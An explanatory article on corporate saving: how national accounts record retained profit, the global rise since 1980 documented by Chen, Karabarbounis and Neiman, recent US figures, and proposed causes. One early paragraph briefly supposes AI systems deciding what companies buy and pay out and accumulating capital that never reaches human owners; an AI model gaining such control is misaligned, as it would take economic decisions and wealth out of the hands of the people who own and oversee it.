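# Rising corporate saving and retained earnings as a sign that output is not reaching households

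## How national accounts record the profit that firms keep

Corporate saving is the income that companies keep in a year after they have paid their suppliers, workers, lenders, tax authorities and shareholders. Economists measure it using the national accounts, the statistical system that also produces gross domestic product (GDP). It is the first place to look for income that firms reinvest instead of distributing. *The Global Rise of Corporate Saving* (Chen, Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2016) puts corporate saving at nearly 15 percent of world GDP in the 2010s, up from below 10 percent around 1980.

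Some of the interest in corporate saving comes from a worry about AI. If AI systems came to decide in practice what companies buy, build and pay out, those companies might keep accumulating capital that never flows to a human owner. In the statistics, such a company would probably look like one that saves a lot.

### The sectors

Most countries compile their accounts using a common manual, the System of National Accounts (SNA). The latest edition, the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), keeps the basic framework of the 2008 edition. The manual groups all resident households, companies and public bodies into five sectors: non-financial corporations, financial corporations, general government, households, and non-profit institutions serving households, such as charities. Economists who study saving usually merge the two corporate sectors and count the non-profits with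 households, which leaves corporations, government and households, plus a "rest of the world" account for dealings with non-residents.

Whether profit kept in a business counts as corporate or household saving depends on how the accounts classify the business. The United Nations' *Chapter 5 (2025 SNA) / Chapter 4 (BPM7)*, the draft of the manual's chapter on sectors, defines a corporation as an entity that can make a profit for its owners, is legally separate from them, and sells most of its output at market prices. Unincorporated businesses also count if they keep complete accounts and behave like companies. A self-employed plumber without separate accounts stays in the household sector, and the profit she leaves in the business is household saving. If she incorporates, the same profit becomes corporate saving, even though the change makes her no richer or poorer.

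Households divide their income between consumption and saving, but companies, in the manual's terms, produce and accumulate and have no final consumption (the central bank is the exception). Any income a company has left after paying everyone with a claim on it is therefore saving by definition, whether or not the company intended to save.

### From value added to net lending

Four identities link what a firm makes to what it saves and lends. They come from the SNA, and Chen and colleagues use them as the backbone of their study. Without minor items such as rent on land, they run:

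> Output = gross value added + goods and services used up in production
>
> Gross value added = wages + taxes on production + gross operating surplus
>
> Gross operating surplus = taxes on profits + interest + dividends + gross saving
>
> Gross saving = investment + net lending

Wages here include employers' social contributions, and taxes are net of subsidies. Gross operating surplus is what remains of the value added in production after wages and production taxes. Investment means spending on non-financial assets, such as buildings, machines, software, research and additions to inventories. Net lending is the saving left after investment, and it is negative when investment exceeds saving.

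A firm that sells goods for 250 and spends 150 on parts, power and outside services has a gross value added of 100. To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats all the firm's taxes as taxes on profits.

| Line in the accounts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gross value added | 100 |
| less wages | 60 |
| = gross operating surplus | 40 |
| less taxes | 7 |
| less interest | 3 |
| less dividends | 10 |
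| = gross saving | 20 |
| less investment | 18 |
| = net lending | 2 |

The firm's labour share, the part of value added that goes to workers, is 60 percent. Its saving rate, which is saving divided by gross value added, is 20 percent.

The reinvested income is part of the firm's saving, and the 18 that the firm spends on equipment and buildings also enters GDP as investment. In his course slides on national accounts, van de Ven (2022) defines GDP on the spending side as consumption plus investment plus exports minus imports. The 20 does not appear in the households' income account. If the lenders and shareholders are all resident households, that account shows 60 of wages, 3 of interest and 10 of dividends.

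Combining the second and third identities gives the relation on which much of the later evidence depends:

> Gross value added = wages + taxes + payments to lenders and owners + gross saving

These pieces must add up to the whole, so the saving rate can rise only if the share of something else falls. If wages drop from 60 to 55 and nothing else changes, saving rises from 20 to 25. If the directors instead pay the extra 5 out as dividends, saving stays at 20 and shareholders have the money. In either case, the firm may not have bought any extra equipment. A higher saving rate is evidence of how firms divide their income, but the fourth identity is needed to find out what they did with the part they kept.

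Statisticians calculate a whole sector's saving the same way, but because companies own shares in other companies, they use dividends paid minus dividends received. A dividend from a subsidiary to its domestic parent therefore does not change the sector's saving.

For the world as a whole, saving must equal investment, as Chen and colleagues point out, but a single sector can save more or less than it invests. If corporations save more than they invest, they are net lenders, and others must invest more than they save and borrow the difference. The borrower might be a government running a deficit or households taking out mortgages to buy new homes.

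### Before and after depreciation

The saving figures so far are gross, meaning before depreciation, which the manuals call consumption of fixed capital. The example firm's machines and buildings lose 14 in value during the year through wear and obsolescence, so its net saving is 20 − 14 = 6.

The difference changes the picture a good deal. Out of the 18 that the firm invests, 14 only makes good what has worn out, and 4 adds to its capital. With the 2 of net lending, that makes 6 again:

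> Net saving = investment − depreciation + net lending = 18 − 14 + 2 = 6

Most of the fifth of value added that the firm kept, on the gross measure, went to keeping the business at its present size, so the gross figure alone could make it seem that the firm withheld more from everyone else than it did. The European Parliament and Council ask for both measures in the European Union's version of the accounting rules, but consider the net one more significant for income because firms must meet the cost of worn-out capital from the income at their disposal. Researchers still commonly use gross figures because depreciation is an estimate and because the gross figure is the one to compare with a firm's total spending on investment.

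American statisticians reach gross saving from the opposite direction, in a layout closer to a company's own books. In the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States*, the table for non-financial companies starts with profits before tax. For the example firm those are 23: the operating surplus of 40, less 3 of interest and 14 of depreciation. Subtracting taxes of 7 and dividends of 10 leaves 6, the net saving. The compilers then add depreciation back and arrive at 20. (The real table also has adjustments for inventories, capital transfers and earnings that foreign subsidiaries retain.)

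### Saving, retained earnings, cash and net lending

Newspapers often confuse four quantities when they report that companies are "sitting on" their profits. Saving is a flow, an amount per year. Retained earnings are a stock, the total on a company's balance sheet of past profits that it has not paid out. Cash is also a stock, but of a single asset. Net lending is a flow, the part of saving that did not go into non-financial assets.

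A firm's retained earnings can grow for years without adding to its cash. Suppose the example firm repeats the same year twenty times and uses the 2 of net lending each year to pay down a bank loan. Company accountants deduct depreciation before they arrive at profit, so retained earnings grow by 6 a year rather than 20, and by 120 over the twenty years. Over the same period the firm adds 80 to its plant (4 a year) and cuts its debt by 40 (2 a year), which accounts for the whole 120. If it had no cash at the start, it has none at the end.

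The firm has already used the 120 to expand its factory and pay down its loan. To pay shareholders that amount in money, it would have to sell equipment, borrow again, or set aside future income. The line on the balance sheet records where the funding came from but not what the firm bought with it.

Repaying a loan counts as lending because the bank gets the money back and can lend it to someone else. In *Note on Reinvested Earnings and Own Funds*, written while she was editing the previous edition of the SNA, Harrison (2007) explains that a firm can use retained earnings for capital formation or capital transfers, and must use whatever is left to buy financial assets or reduce liabilities. Share buybacks reduce liabilities, since statisticians treat them as the reverse of issuing shares, and they leave saving unchanged.

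If the firm had invested 25 in a year, its net lending would have been −5 and it would have had to borrow, but its retained earnings would still have risen by 6. A young company that has sold shares and made losses ever since may hold plenty of cash but have negative retained earnings. Apple has been a large net lender. According to Chen and colleagues, it has generally invested about 20 to 30 percent of its gross value added, while its saving had reached nearly 60 percent by 2013. The difference had to go into financial assets, debt repayment or buybacks.

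Harrison also shows how the yearly flow connects to the balance sheet. In her worked figures, non-financial corporations have 96 of income available for distribution. They distribute 48 and retain 48, and the amount retained equals the sector's saving. For a single year, "earnings retained" and "saving" can therefore mean the same thing. Confusion arises when people compare the year's flow with the accumulated total. *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Net Saving Excluding Foreign Earnings Retained Abroad*, a series in FRED, the data library of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives about $796 billion for American companies in 2025 and $567 billion for 2024. Each figure is one year's saving, so the difference between them is the increase in yearly saving, not an amount saved in either year.

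Adding up every year's saving would not give what firms are worth, because asset prices also change. If the example firm's land rises in value from 50 to 70, its wealth rises by 20 but its saving stays the same, because statisticians record the gain as a revaluation, not as income. Company reports and national accounts also treat research spending differently. Companies usually count it as a cost, which lowers their reported profit, while the national accounts count it as investment. Chen and colleagues therefore add it back when they calculate saving from company reports, so a firm that spends heavily on research saves more by their measure than its income statement suggests.

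### Who owns what the firm keeps

This does not mean that households have lost the 20, because the shareholders collectively own the firm. They normally elect the board, and if the firm closes, they are entitled to whatever remains after it has sold its assets and paid its debts. But they cannot individually withdraw the year's profit. According to the United Nations text, the directors decide how much to distribute as dividends.

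The profit a firm keeps should reach its owners first as wealth. Harrison reasons that all retained earnings should count as raising the value of the firm's shares, but she adds that nothing guarantees the stock market value will rise to match. A company's share price can fall in a year when it retains a profit.

Statisticians treat the profit a firm keeps as income for some of its owners. When a foreign company holds a large enough stake to count as a direct investor, they record its share of the retained profit as though the firm had paid it out and the owner had immediately reinvested it. Harrison gives the example of an enterprise with 60 of undistributed earnings. If it is fully foreign-owned, all 60 count as the owner's income and the enterprise shows no retained earnings. If foreigners own two thirds, 40 go to them and 20 remain as the enterprise's saving. The IMF notes that the manual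 applies this treatment to foreign direct investment and investment funds but not to other shareholdings, so a local family that holds shares in a firm directly gets no such entry in its income. Measured corporate saving therefore depends partly on a convention about whose income it is. If a foreign parent bought the whole of the example firm, the firm's net saving would drop from 6 to zero even if it did nothing different with its money.

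Reinvestment may also reach households later, as income they can spend. The twenty identical years above left out the extra plant's earnings. At a return of 10 percent, 80 of extra capital would earn 8 a year before tax, nearly enough to double the dividend. Workers could also gain if better equipment made their labour more valuable, and customers could gain from lower prices. But none of these gains follows from the identities. The directors might reinvest the 8 as well, and new machines might replace workers instead of raising their pay.

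A shareholder who does not want to wait can sell her shares, but the money comes from the buyer, often another household or its pension fund, and the retained profit stays in the firm. Households as a whole receive that income only when the firm pays more to workers or owners, or charges its customers less.

A firm that reinvests its profit for three decades before paying out generously has the same entries in each of those years as a firm that will never pay out. Whether a firm eventually pays out depends on who controls its board. Shareholders have that power in law, but the United Nations text observes that many of them do not vote, so a small, organised minority may be able to control a corporation's policy.

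## The rise in corporate saving since 1980

Most of what economists know about the long-run trend in corporate saving comes from one dataset. Chen and colleagues collected the national accounts of 66 countries from the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In a summary of their 2017 paper, they estimated that corporate saving rose from roughly 9 percent of world GDP in 1980 to almost 14 percent in 2015. Their 2016 draft gave a slightly higher end figure of "nearly 15 percent". The increase began well before the financial crisis of 2008.

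Chen and colleagues found that between 1980 and 2013, corporate saving rose by nearly 5 percentage points of world GDP while household saving fell by nearly 6. Government saving moved with the business cycle and had no long-run trend. In the early 1980s household saving funded most of the world's investment, but by the 2010s corporate saving funded nearly two thirds of it.

### Building a global series

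Countries enter the dataset at different dates, so a simple world average would jump whenever a country with high-saving companies joined. The data for 1980 cover only eight countries: Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United States. Britain enters in 1989 and China in 1992, and by 2007 the sample has over 60 countries with more than 85 percent of world GDP.

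To avoid this, Chen and colleagues ran a regression for each sector that splits every observation into three parts:

> Sector saving ÷ GDP = a fixed level for the country + a common level for the year + a remainder

Suppose companies in country A save 8 percent of GDP in the first year and 10 percent in the second. Country B, an economy of the same size, enters the data in the second year with corporate saving of 20 percent. The simple average rises from 8 to 15 percent, but the regression treats B's higher saving as a permanent feature of B and shows a rise of only 2 percentage points. The regression weights each country by its GDP at market exchange rates. Because its yearly terms give only changes, the economists calculated the world level for 2013 and used those changes to work backwards.

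The method cannot recover what happened in a country before its data begin, so the first decade of the "global" series describes only eight rich economies. The largest economies also dominate the series because of how it is weighted. As a check, the economists estimated a separate trend for each of the 52 countries with at least ten years of data. The corporate saving rate (saving as a share of the corporate sector's value added) rose in more than two thirds of them, including all ten of the world's largest economies. Of the continental regions, only Latin America and the Caribbean had no increase.

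The corporate sector produced between 59 and 62 percent of world GDP in every year of the sample, so corporate saving did not rise relative to GDP because companies took over more of the economy from family businesses and government. Since the sector produces about 60 percent of GDP, an extra 5 points of GDP in corporate saving equals a little over 8 points of the sector's value added, close to the rise of roughly 9 points that Chen and colleagues measured directly. Financial corporations save only about a tenth as much as other companies, so they hardly affect the result.

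Multinationals are a harder problem because a company that books its profits in a low-tax country can change the saving rates of both countries involved. These changes should cancel out in the global total, but only if the data include both countries, and the dataset has less than ten years of figures for Bermuda, Luxembourg and Switzerland. Chen and colleagues answer that Ireland and the Netherlands, two other popular destinations for profits, have long series and also show large increases in corporate saving.

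### What shrank as saving grew

In the global data, taxes and payments to lenders and owners have barely changed as shares of corporate value added since 1980. The labour share fell, and the saving share rose by about the same amount.

For 30 OECD countries the economists could also separate dividends from interest. Dividends stayed at about 10 percent of corporate value added, and net interest stayed close to zero. Companies therefore did not need to cut dividends in order to save more. Dividing 9 and 14 percent of GDP by the corporate sector's 60 percent share gives saving rates of about 15 and 23 percent. If dividends were 10 percent throughout, profits before dividends grew from 25 to 33 percent of value added, and the part that shareholders received as dividends fell from two fifths to three tenths. (This is only a rough guide, because the separate dividend figures begin around 1990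 and leave out most developing countries.)

The labour share figures are also less reliable for some countries. Where a country did not report a labour share for its corporations, Chen and colleagues estimated one from the labour share of the whole economy, so the fall within corporations there is partly an assumption.

The decomposition shows which payment shrank, but not why. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the change to cheaper capital, lower corporate taxes and higher markups, but this explanation depends on their economic model. Pay can rise even when the labour share falls. If a company's value added grows from 100 to 150 while its labour share drops from 60 to 57 percent, its wage bill rises from 60 to 85.5.

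### What the fall in household saving means

Household saving is what remains of household income after consumption, so it can fall while consumption holds up. A rise in corporate saving alongside a fall in household saving therefore does not by itself show that companies are taking money that households used to spend.

World totals suggest that this happened. Total saving stayed fairly constant as a share of world GDP, so consumption, the rest of world output, must have too. The table is a simplified version with invented figures, except those for corporate saving, which follow the data.

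| Percent of GDP | 1980 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Household income after tax | 75 | 70 |
| of which consumption | 60 | 60 |
| of which saving | 15 | 10 |
| Corporate saving | 9 | 14 |
| Government income, all spent on public services | 16 | 16 |

In this example, households receive 5 percentage points less of GDP as income, but they save less and consume the same share of GDP as before. The real pattern was probably similar, but world consumption includes government services, and Chen and colleagues do not report household consumption separately. If governments consumed a larger share of output in 2015 than in 1980, households consumed a smaller share.

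Part of the extra corporate saving is probably output that did not reach households as income, but the increase is much weaker evidence that households had to consume less. The totals also do not show which households were affected. Workers without shares may have saved less because their pay grew more slowly than the economy, while shareholders who regard company profits as their own may have saved less because the companies were saving for them.

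In the study, household saving fell from roughly 50 to 30 percent of the value added that households themselves produce, much of which is the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. That value added is far smaller than household income, so families never saved half their income.

### Apple and everyone else

Apple is an extreme case of the same pattern. Its saving rate was between 20 and 30 percent in the late 1980s and 1990s, then rose to nearly 60 percent by 2013 as profits soared and dividends did not keep pace. That increase of at least 30 percentage points, compared with about 9 for corporations worldwide, raises the possibility that a few very profitable companies explain the global trend.

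Chen and colleagues used Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts, to study listed non-financial companies for which they could calculate at least ten years of saving rates. In 2013 these companies produced about $15.5 trillion of value added, roughly 60 percent of the world total for non-financial corporations.

Company accounts do not normally report value added, because they seldom separate wages from bought-in goods and services. The economists estimated it:

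> Value added = sales − π × (operating expenses − depreciation − research spending)

Here π is the share of bought-in goods and services in the running costs of the firm's industry. The national accounts report this share. The firm in the previous section had sales of 250, bought-in goods of 150, wages of 60 and depreciation of 14. Its operating expenses are 224, or 210 without depreciation. If its industry has the same mix of costs, π is 150/210 and the formula correctly gives a value added of 100. If the rest of the industry buys in more, so that π is 0.8, the formula gives a value added of only 82. The firm's saving of 20 then produces a saving rate of 24 percent instead of the correct 20 percent.

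Saving itself does not have to be estimated this way. Errors in value added can distort a single firm's saving rate, but they seem to matter less in the aggregate. The global saving rate calculated from the combined company data closely tracks the one from national accounts.

The economists then split the increase into shifts between industries and changes within them. Suppose two industries of equal size save 10 and 30 percent of their value added, for an average of 20. If the second grows to 60 percent of the economy, the average rises to 22 because of a shift between industries, although neither has changed its own saving rate. If each instead raises its rate by 2 points, the average also reaches 22, but the change is within industries. Of the 8.7-point rise in the company data between 1989 and 2013, 7.6 points came from within industries. In the United States, shifts between industries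 lowered the saving rate.

Saving rates rose by 2.8 percentage points per decade in electronics and electrical manufacturing and by 2.4 in services, but fell by 3.4 in information and communications, so the overall rise cannot be explained simply by technology companies. Rates also fell in transport and utilities. The three industries with falling rates made up only 14.5 percent of value added in the sample.

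The rise in saving within industries could still come from one giant firm in each. Chen and colleagues found little connection between a firm's size and its saving rate. A firm with twice the sales of another has a saving rate only about 0.02 points higher. When they sorted firms into four groups by size, nearly all of the increase again came from within the groups. This second test does not rule out a role for the giants, because the top group also contains many other firms. If a firm like Apple grew at the expense of a less profitable large firm, that would count as a change within the group.

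A comparison that weights every firm equally provides better evidence. When a firm's operating surplus grew by one percentage point of value added more than another's, its saving typically grew by 0.81 points more and its taxes by 0.14 points more. Dividends and interest hardly responded. Weighting the firms by value added generally gave similar results. Apple's behaviour was therefore common among firms whose profits grew, even if few had profits that grew as much.

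Firms ten years older save only about 0.3 points less, but age may explain more of the rise in saving over time. Among firms whose age was known, the saving rate rose by 12.4 points. Comparing the first year with the last attributes about 10 of those points to changes within age groups, while adding up the year-by-year changes attributes 7.6 to changes within groups and 4.8 to shifts between them. The ten-year rule also excludes many companies that failed young, so the data are of little use for studying how start-ups save.

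### After 2013

The published global series ends in 2015. Corporate saving had already risen by nearly 5 points by 2013, so it probably changed little in the next two years, although rounding could hide a modest move. More recent American figures cover only undistributed profits, which are what remains after tax and dividends. Because these profits are also net of depreciation, they are much smaller than the gross saving that Chen and colleagues measured.

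According to the Federal Reserve, American corporations' undistributed profits grew 30 percent from 2022 to 2024, from $979 billion to $1,273 billion, while dividends grew 10 percent. Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) figures reported in *US Corporate Profits Revised Higher in Q3* (Gabriel, 2026) show that undistributed profits rose 14.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and dividends 0.1 percent.

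The table covers the next two quarters. Amounts are in billions of dollars at annual rates, so each is four times the quarter's actual flow. The first row comes from FRED's *Net private saving* (2026), the second from FRED's *Corporate Business; Net Dividends Paid, Transactions* (2026), and the third from FRED's *Net value added of nonfinancial corporate business* (2026).

| | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 |
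|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistributed profits, all corporations | 1,080 | 1,098 | 1,331 | 1,522 | 1,618 |
| Dividends, all corporations | 2,256 | 2,258 | 2,261 | 2,270 | 2,299 |
| Undistributed profits, non-financial corporations, adjusted | 647 | 870 | 860 | 807 | 744 |

Over the year, undistributed profits for all corporations rose by half and dividends by 2 percent. But the third row peaks in the second quarter of 2025 and then declines. It leaves out banks and profits earned abroad. Unlike the first row, it also excludes gains that come only from changes in inventory prices, and it uses statisticians' own estimate of depreciation instead of the amount companies claim.

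These adjustments also explain why the first row rises by 21 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while Gabriel's figure was 14.9 percent. On the adjusted basis, growth across all corporations had stopped by early 2026. Trading Economics' *United States Corporate Profits* (2026) reports that profits fell from $3,606 billion to $3,590 billion in the first quarter. After dividends, the amount left fell from about $1,336 billion to $1,291 billion. On either basis, companies were still keeping more than they had a year earlier.

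Profits then started to climb again. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (November 2026) estimates that adjusted profits before tax rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third. Adding the third-quarter increase to the second-quarter level in BEA's *Corporate Profits* gives an annual rate of about $4,915 billion, compared with $3,736 billion in 2024. Companies still had to pay taxes and dividends out of these profits, so the total does not show how much they kept.

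American companies were very probably keeping still more of their profit by the autumn of 2026, at least before statisticians' adjustments. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) puts profits after tax at $4.42 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $3.59 trillion a year earlier. The earlier figure matches the Federal Reserve's unadjusted figure for the same quarter. Dividends would have had to grow by more than a third within the year to absorb the increase, but they had grown by 2 percent in the year to the first quarter.

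## Why firms came to keep more of their income

Corporate saving rose because profits grew as a share of value added and directors did not raise dividends to match. Cheaper capital, tax cuts and market power could each have raised profits, but it is harder to explain why dividends did not keep up.

### Dividends that lag behind profits

Managers try to keep dividends smooth, so when profits rise they increase the dividend cautiously. Chen and colleagues trace this observation to Lintner, who described it in 1956, and point to a 2005 survey by Brav and colleagues as newer evidence. To put a number on it, they related each listed firm's dividends to its sales and the book value of its capital over time. With κ as a constant that sets the general level, they estimated:

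> Dividends = κ × sales^0.63 × capital^0.05

The exponents add up to less than one, so a firm that doubles in size raises its dividend by only about 60 percent. The example firm from the first section paid dividends of 10 out of value added of 100. If every other line in its accounts doubled, it would pay 16 out of 200, and its saving rate would rise from 20 to 22 percent.

The estimate may be too low for the long run. Year-to-year changes in sales are often temporary, and managers who smooth dividends ignore temporary changes. Over thirty years they had time to adjust dividends, but dividends stayed flat as a share of value added while profits grew.

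Shareholders may not have minded firms keeping more of their income. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that OECD countries taxed dividends about 9 percentage points more heavily than capital gains, which gives shareholders a reason to prefer buybacks or a higher share price to dividends. Because statisticians do not subtract buybacks from corporate saving, a firm that replaces dividends with buybacks raises measured saving even if shareholders receive the same amount of money.

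### A model in which households own every firm

To study what raised profits, Chen and colleagues built a mathematical model of the world economy. Households own all the firms, and managers try to maximise what shareholders receive after tax. A firm that wants new equipment can pay for it in three ways, two of which have a drawback:

- It can borrow, but only up to 1.7 times the value of its capital, which serves as collateral. That was the average ratio of debt to capital among listed firms. Interest is tax-deductible, so firms borrow as much as they can.
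- It can issue shares, but it loses 2.8 percent of the money raised to fees and other costs.
- It can use its own saving, which avoids both the borrowing limit and the cost of issuing shares.

Firms therefore often prefer to fund investment from saving. They set dividends by the rule above and spend any profit left after dividends and investment on buybacks, which in the model stand for every use of spare funds that shareholders value.

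The economists set the model to match the early 1980s, when companies saved 16.2 percent of their value added. They then changed the conditions firms face to those of 2009–2013 and calculated where the economy would settle. To see how much each change mattered, they reset one condition at a time to its old value. The table gives the main results from their 2016 draft. Its last two columns show how many percentage points the saving rate would have risen without the change in that row, for two values of the elasticity of substitution.

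| Condition | Start | End | Saving rise without it, elasticity 1.25 | Saving rise without it, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real interest rate | 4.3% | 0.9% | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Corporate tax rate | 48% | 25% | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Share of value added that comes from markups | 5.0% | 6.2% | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Relative price of investment goods | 100 | 80 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| *Nothing removed* | | | 8.1 | 5.4 |

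The model also includes slower growth, faster depreciation and higher taxes on investment. Faster depreciation and higher investment taxes each reduced saving slightly.

### Cheaper capital

Lower interest rates, cheaper machines and lower corporate taxes all reduce the cost of capital, which is what a firm must earn each year on a unit of capital to justify holding it. In the model this cost falls from 15.3 to 12.2 percent. Firms respond by using more capital for each worker. Whether that lowers the labour share depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital when their relative prices change.

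Suppose capital becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, firms use 11 percent more capital per worker, which keeps the ratio of capital spending to wages unchanged. If it is 1.25, they use 14 percent more, so spending on capital grows relative to wages and the labour share falls. If it is below 1, firms add too little capital to offset its lower price, and the labour share rises.

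For a single representative firm, Chen and colleagues write this as:

> Labour share = (1 ÷ μ) × [1 − α^σ × (A ÷ μR)^(σ − 1)]

Here μ is the markup (price divided by cost), R is the cost of capital, A is productivity, α is the weight of capital in production and σ is the elasticity. If σ equals 1, the last exponent is zero and R drops out, so cheaper capital cannot change the labour share. If σ is greater than 1, a lower R increases the subtracted term and so reduces the labour share.

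Saving in the model still rises with an elasticity of 1, but by 5.4 points instead of 8.1. The labour share in the model falls by only 0.8 points, compared with an actual fall of 5.4 points. The higher elasticity is therefore needed mainly to link cheap capital to the fall in the labour share.

The elasticity of 1.25 comes from earlier work by Karabarbounis and Neiman, who compared changes in the labour share and in the price of investment goods across countries. It is the most disputable number in the model, because many other economists have estimated values below 1. If they are right, cheaper capital should have pushed the labour share up, and something else must explain its fall.

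The corporate saving rate would still have risen by 4.5 points if interest rates and growth had both stayed at their old values. If only interest rates had stayed high, it would have fallen by 1.5 points. Interest rates therefore appear to matter most, but the second calculation still includes the slowdown in growth, and firms in a stagnant economy need less new equipment.

It is also unclear how much low interest rates contributed to the rise in corporate saving. Companies that are net lenders add to the supply of funds, which tends to push rates down. In the model, rates fall because households become more patient and growth slows, so the calculation cannot measure how much of the actual fall in rates came from corporate saving.

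### Lower taxes

Tax cuts left companies with more of their growing profits, even though corporate taxes barely changed as a share of value added. At a rate of 48 percent, a company pays about 7 in tax on a taxable profit of 15. At 25 percent, it pays the same amount on a profit of 28. At 48 percent, the tax on the higher profit would have been more than 13, leaving the company with about 6 less to keep or distribute.

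In the model, the tax cut accounts for about 3 of the 8.1 points. Without it, companies would have remained net borrowers. This estimate probably relies too heavily on headline tax rates. What a company actually pays also depends on its deductions and on where it reports its profits, so halving the rate does not necessarily halve the tax it pays.

### Market power

A firm with few competitors can charge more without paying its workers or suppliers more. In the model, the markup rises from about 5 percent above cost to just under 7 percent. Without this small increase, saving would have risen by 5.5 points instead of 8.1, and the labour share would have fallen by about half as much.

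A much larger increase in markups could explain the whole fall in the labour share without an elasticity above 1. When Chen and colleagues tried this, the profit from markups had to grow from 5 to 13.4 percent of value added, which means prices about 15 percent above cost. The labour share then fell as much as in the data, but saving rose by 13 points, far more than it actually did, and dividends fell by 4 points, when in reality they had held steady.

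This result counts against markups as the only cause, but it depends on a rule that ties dividends to sales and capital. Under that rule, when a firm earns more on the same sales, almost all the extra profit becomes saving. If directors also considered profits when setting dividends, shareholders would receive more of the gain, and the markup explanation would fit the data better.

Chen and colleagues found no evidence that changes in the market power of particular firms or industries were a main cause of the increase in saving, which was too widespread for that. But a moderate rise in markups across most industries would produce an equally widespread increase, so their evidence does not rule it out.

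### How well the model fits

With all the changes included, the saving rate in the model rises by 8.1 points, compared with 8.5 in the data. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Chen and colleagues chose the size of the rise in markups, rather than measuring it, so that the labour share in the model would fall by the right amount. They also increased a lump-sum government payment to firms by 2.2 percent of output to keep taxes as stable as in the data. The increase goes directly into saving in the model's accounts, so it supplies about 2 of the 8.1 points.

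Saving is what remains after all other payments, so a model that reproduces those payments will also roughly reproduce saving, even if the causes in the model are wrong.

Net lending is a harder test of the model because it also depends on investment. It rises by 6.2 points of value added in the model and by 9.1 in the data, so the model explains about two thirds of the increase. Most of the shortfall comes from investment, which rises by 1.9 points in the model but fell by 0.6 in the data.

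The model leaves a good part of the fall in household saving unexplained. Chen and colleagues note that a rise of about 6 points in corporate net lending implies an equal fall in household saving, close to the fall of nearly 6 points of world GDP in the data. But corporations produce all of GDP in the model and only about 60 percent of it in reality, so a rise of 6.2 points of corporate value added is less than 4 points of GDP.

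### Assets that lenders will not accept

Although capital became cheaper, companies did not invest a larger share of their value added. One possible reason is that more of the capital they needed was intangible, such as software, designs and research. A bank can seize and sell a warehouse if the borrower defaults, but it may get very little for half-finished software. According to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why are U.S. firms holding more cash?* (2018), firms that rely more on intangible capital can borrow less because they can pledge only tangible capital as collateral.

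Such firms have to save before they invest, and low interest rates can make this harder. Suppose a company needs 100 in eight years for a project that no bank will finance. It must set aside about 11 a year if its savings earn 4 percent, but about 12 if they earn 1 percent. *How Stimulative are Low Real Interest Rates for Intangible Capital?* (2020) calls this the "Saving Channel". It works against the more familiar effect of low rates, easier borrowing. In the study's model, the saving channel outweighs that effect for firms that depend on intangibles, and the growth of intangible capital greatly weakens the boost that low rates give to investment.

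This could explain why investment disappointed and why directors kept the extra profit, but not where that profit came from. If firms had saved more only because they could not borrow, they would have had to pay out less, but dividends held steady relative to value added.

The evidence on borrowing is mixed. Chen and colleagues report that the ratio of debt to capital among listed firms was fairly stable worldwide and rose somewhat in the United States, which is surprising if firms had lost the ability to borrow. However, they measured capital at book value, which leaves out most of the intangible assets that firms develop themselves, so debt may have fallen relative to everything the firms owned. The industry figures also offer little support for the borrowing explanation, since saving rates fell in information and communications, where intangibles are especially important.

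### How far the labour share fell

The explanations based on cheap capital and markups hold only if the labour share really fell, but economists disagree about how much of the measured fall comes from the way statisticians classify income.

Housing affects the labour share of a whole economy. Suppose companies produce 90 and pay wages of 54, while homes provide services worth 10 in rent, including the rent homeowners notionally pay themselves. Wages are 54 percent of the total. If rents double, wages fall to 49 percent of the total, although companies still pay out 60 percent of their value added as wages. Chen and colleagues use the labour share of corporations, which excludes homes owned by households. Housing can still affect the figures they estimated from whole-economy labour shares.

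Self-employment causes a similar problem. A shopkeeper's income is partly pay for her work and partly a return on her shop, and statisticians have to guess how to divide it. Corporate figures avoid most of this guesswork, but the problem returns if the shopkeeper incorporates, because she can then pay herself a salary of 50 or take the same 50 as profit. Taking it as profit lowers the corporate labour share, but doesn't raise corporate saving if she withdraws the money as a dividend. Owner-managers' choices can therefore account for part of a fall in the labour share without explaining why companies kept more of their income.

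Research and software have a more direct effect on measured saving. Suppose the example firm's own programmers write software worth 5 that statisticians have so far treated as a running cost. If they start to count it as investment, the firm's accounts change as follows:

| | Software as a running cost | Software as investment |
|---|---|---|
| Gross value added | 100 | 105 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 |
| Labour share | 60% | 57% |
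| Gross saving | 20 | 25 |
| Saving rate | 20% | 24% |
| Investment | 18 | 23 |
| Net lending | 2 | 2 |

When statisticians count spending on research and software as investment instead of a running cost, a firm's recorded profit and saving rise, although it has paid its workers the same and has no more money than before. Statisticians normally revise earlier years as well, so the change does not by itself create an upward trend. But if spending on research and software grows faster than the rest of the economy, the measured labour share falls and the saving rate rises, even when the older method would have shown no change.

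Counting research as investment raises corporate saving and investment by the same amount, so it does not change net lending. It therefore cannot explain the 9.1-point improvement in corporate net lending. That improvement is stronger evidence that companies had more money left over than the saving rate is.

Paying employees in shares can also affect net lending. *Human Capitalists*, by Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan, examines this kind of pay. According to Zwick's *Discussion of “Human Capitalists”* (2022), the labour income missing from the usual figures accounts for a third of the fall in the labour share in manufacturing, and for the whole fall among non-production workers, such as managers and engineers.

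If the example firm pays 5 of its 60 in wages with new shares and statisticians do not record the shares as pay, its measured wages fall to 55, its saving rises to 25 and its net lending rises to 7. The firm has 5 more in cash, but its employees have received part of the company in return. Recording the shares as pay would return saving to 20 and show the other 5 as money raised from the workers as new shareholders. Zwick does not estimate how much this adds to corporate saving, and the results for manufacturing may not hold for other industries.

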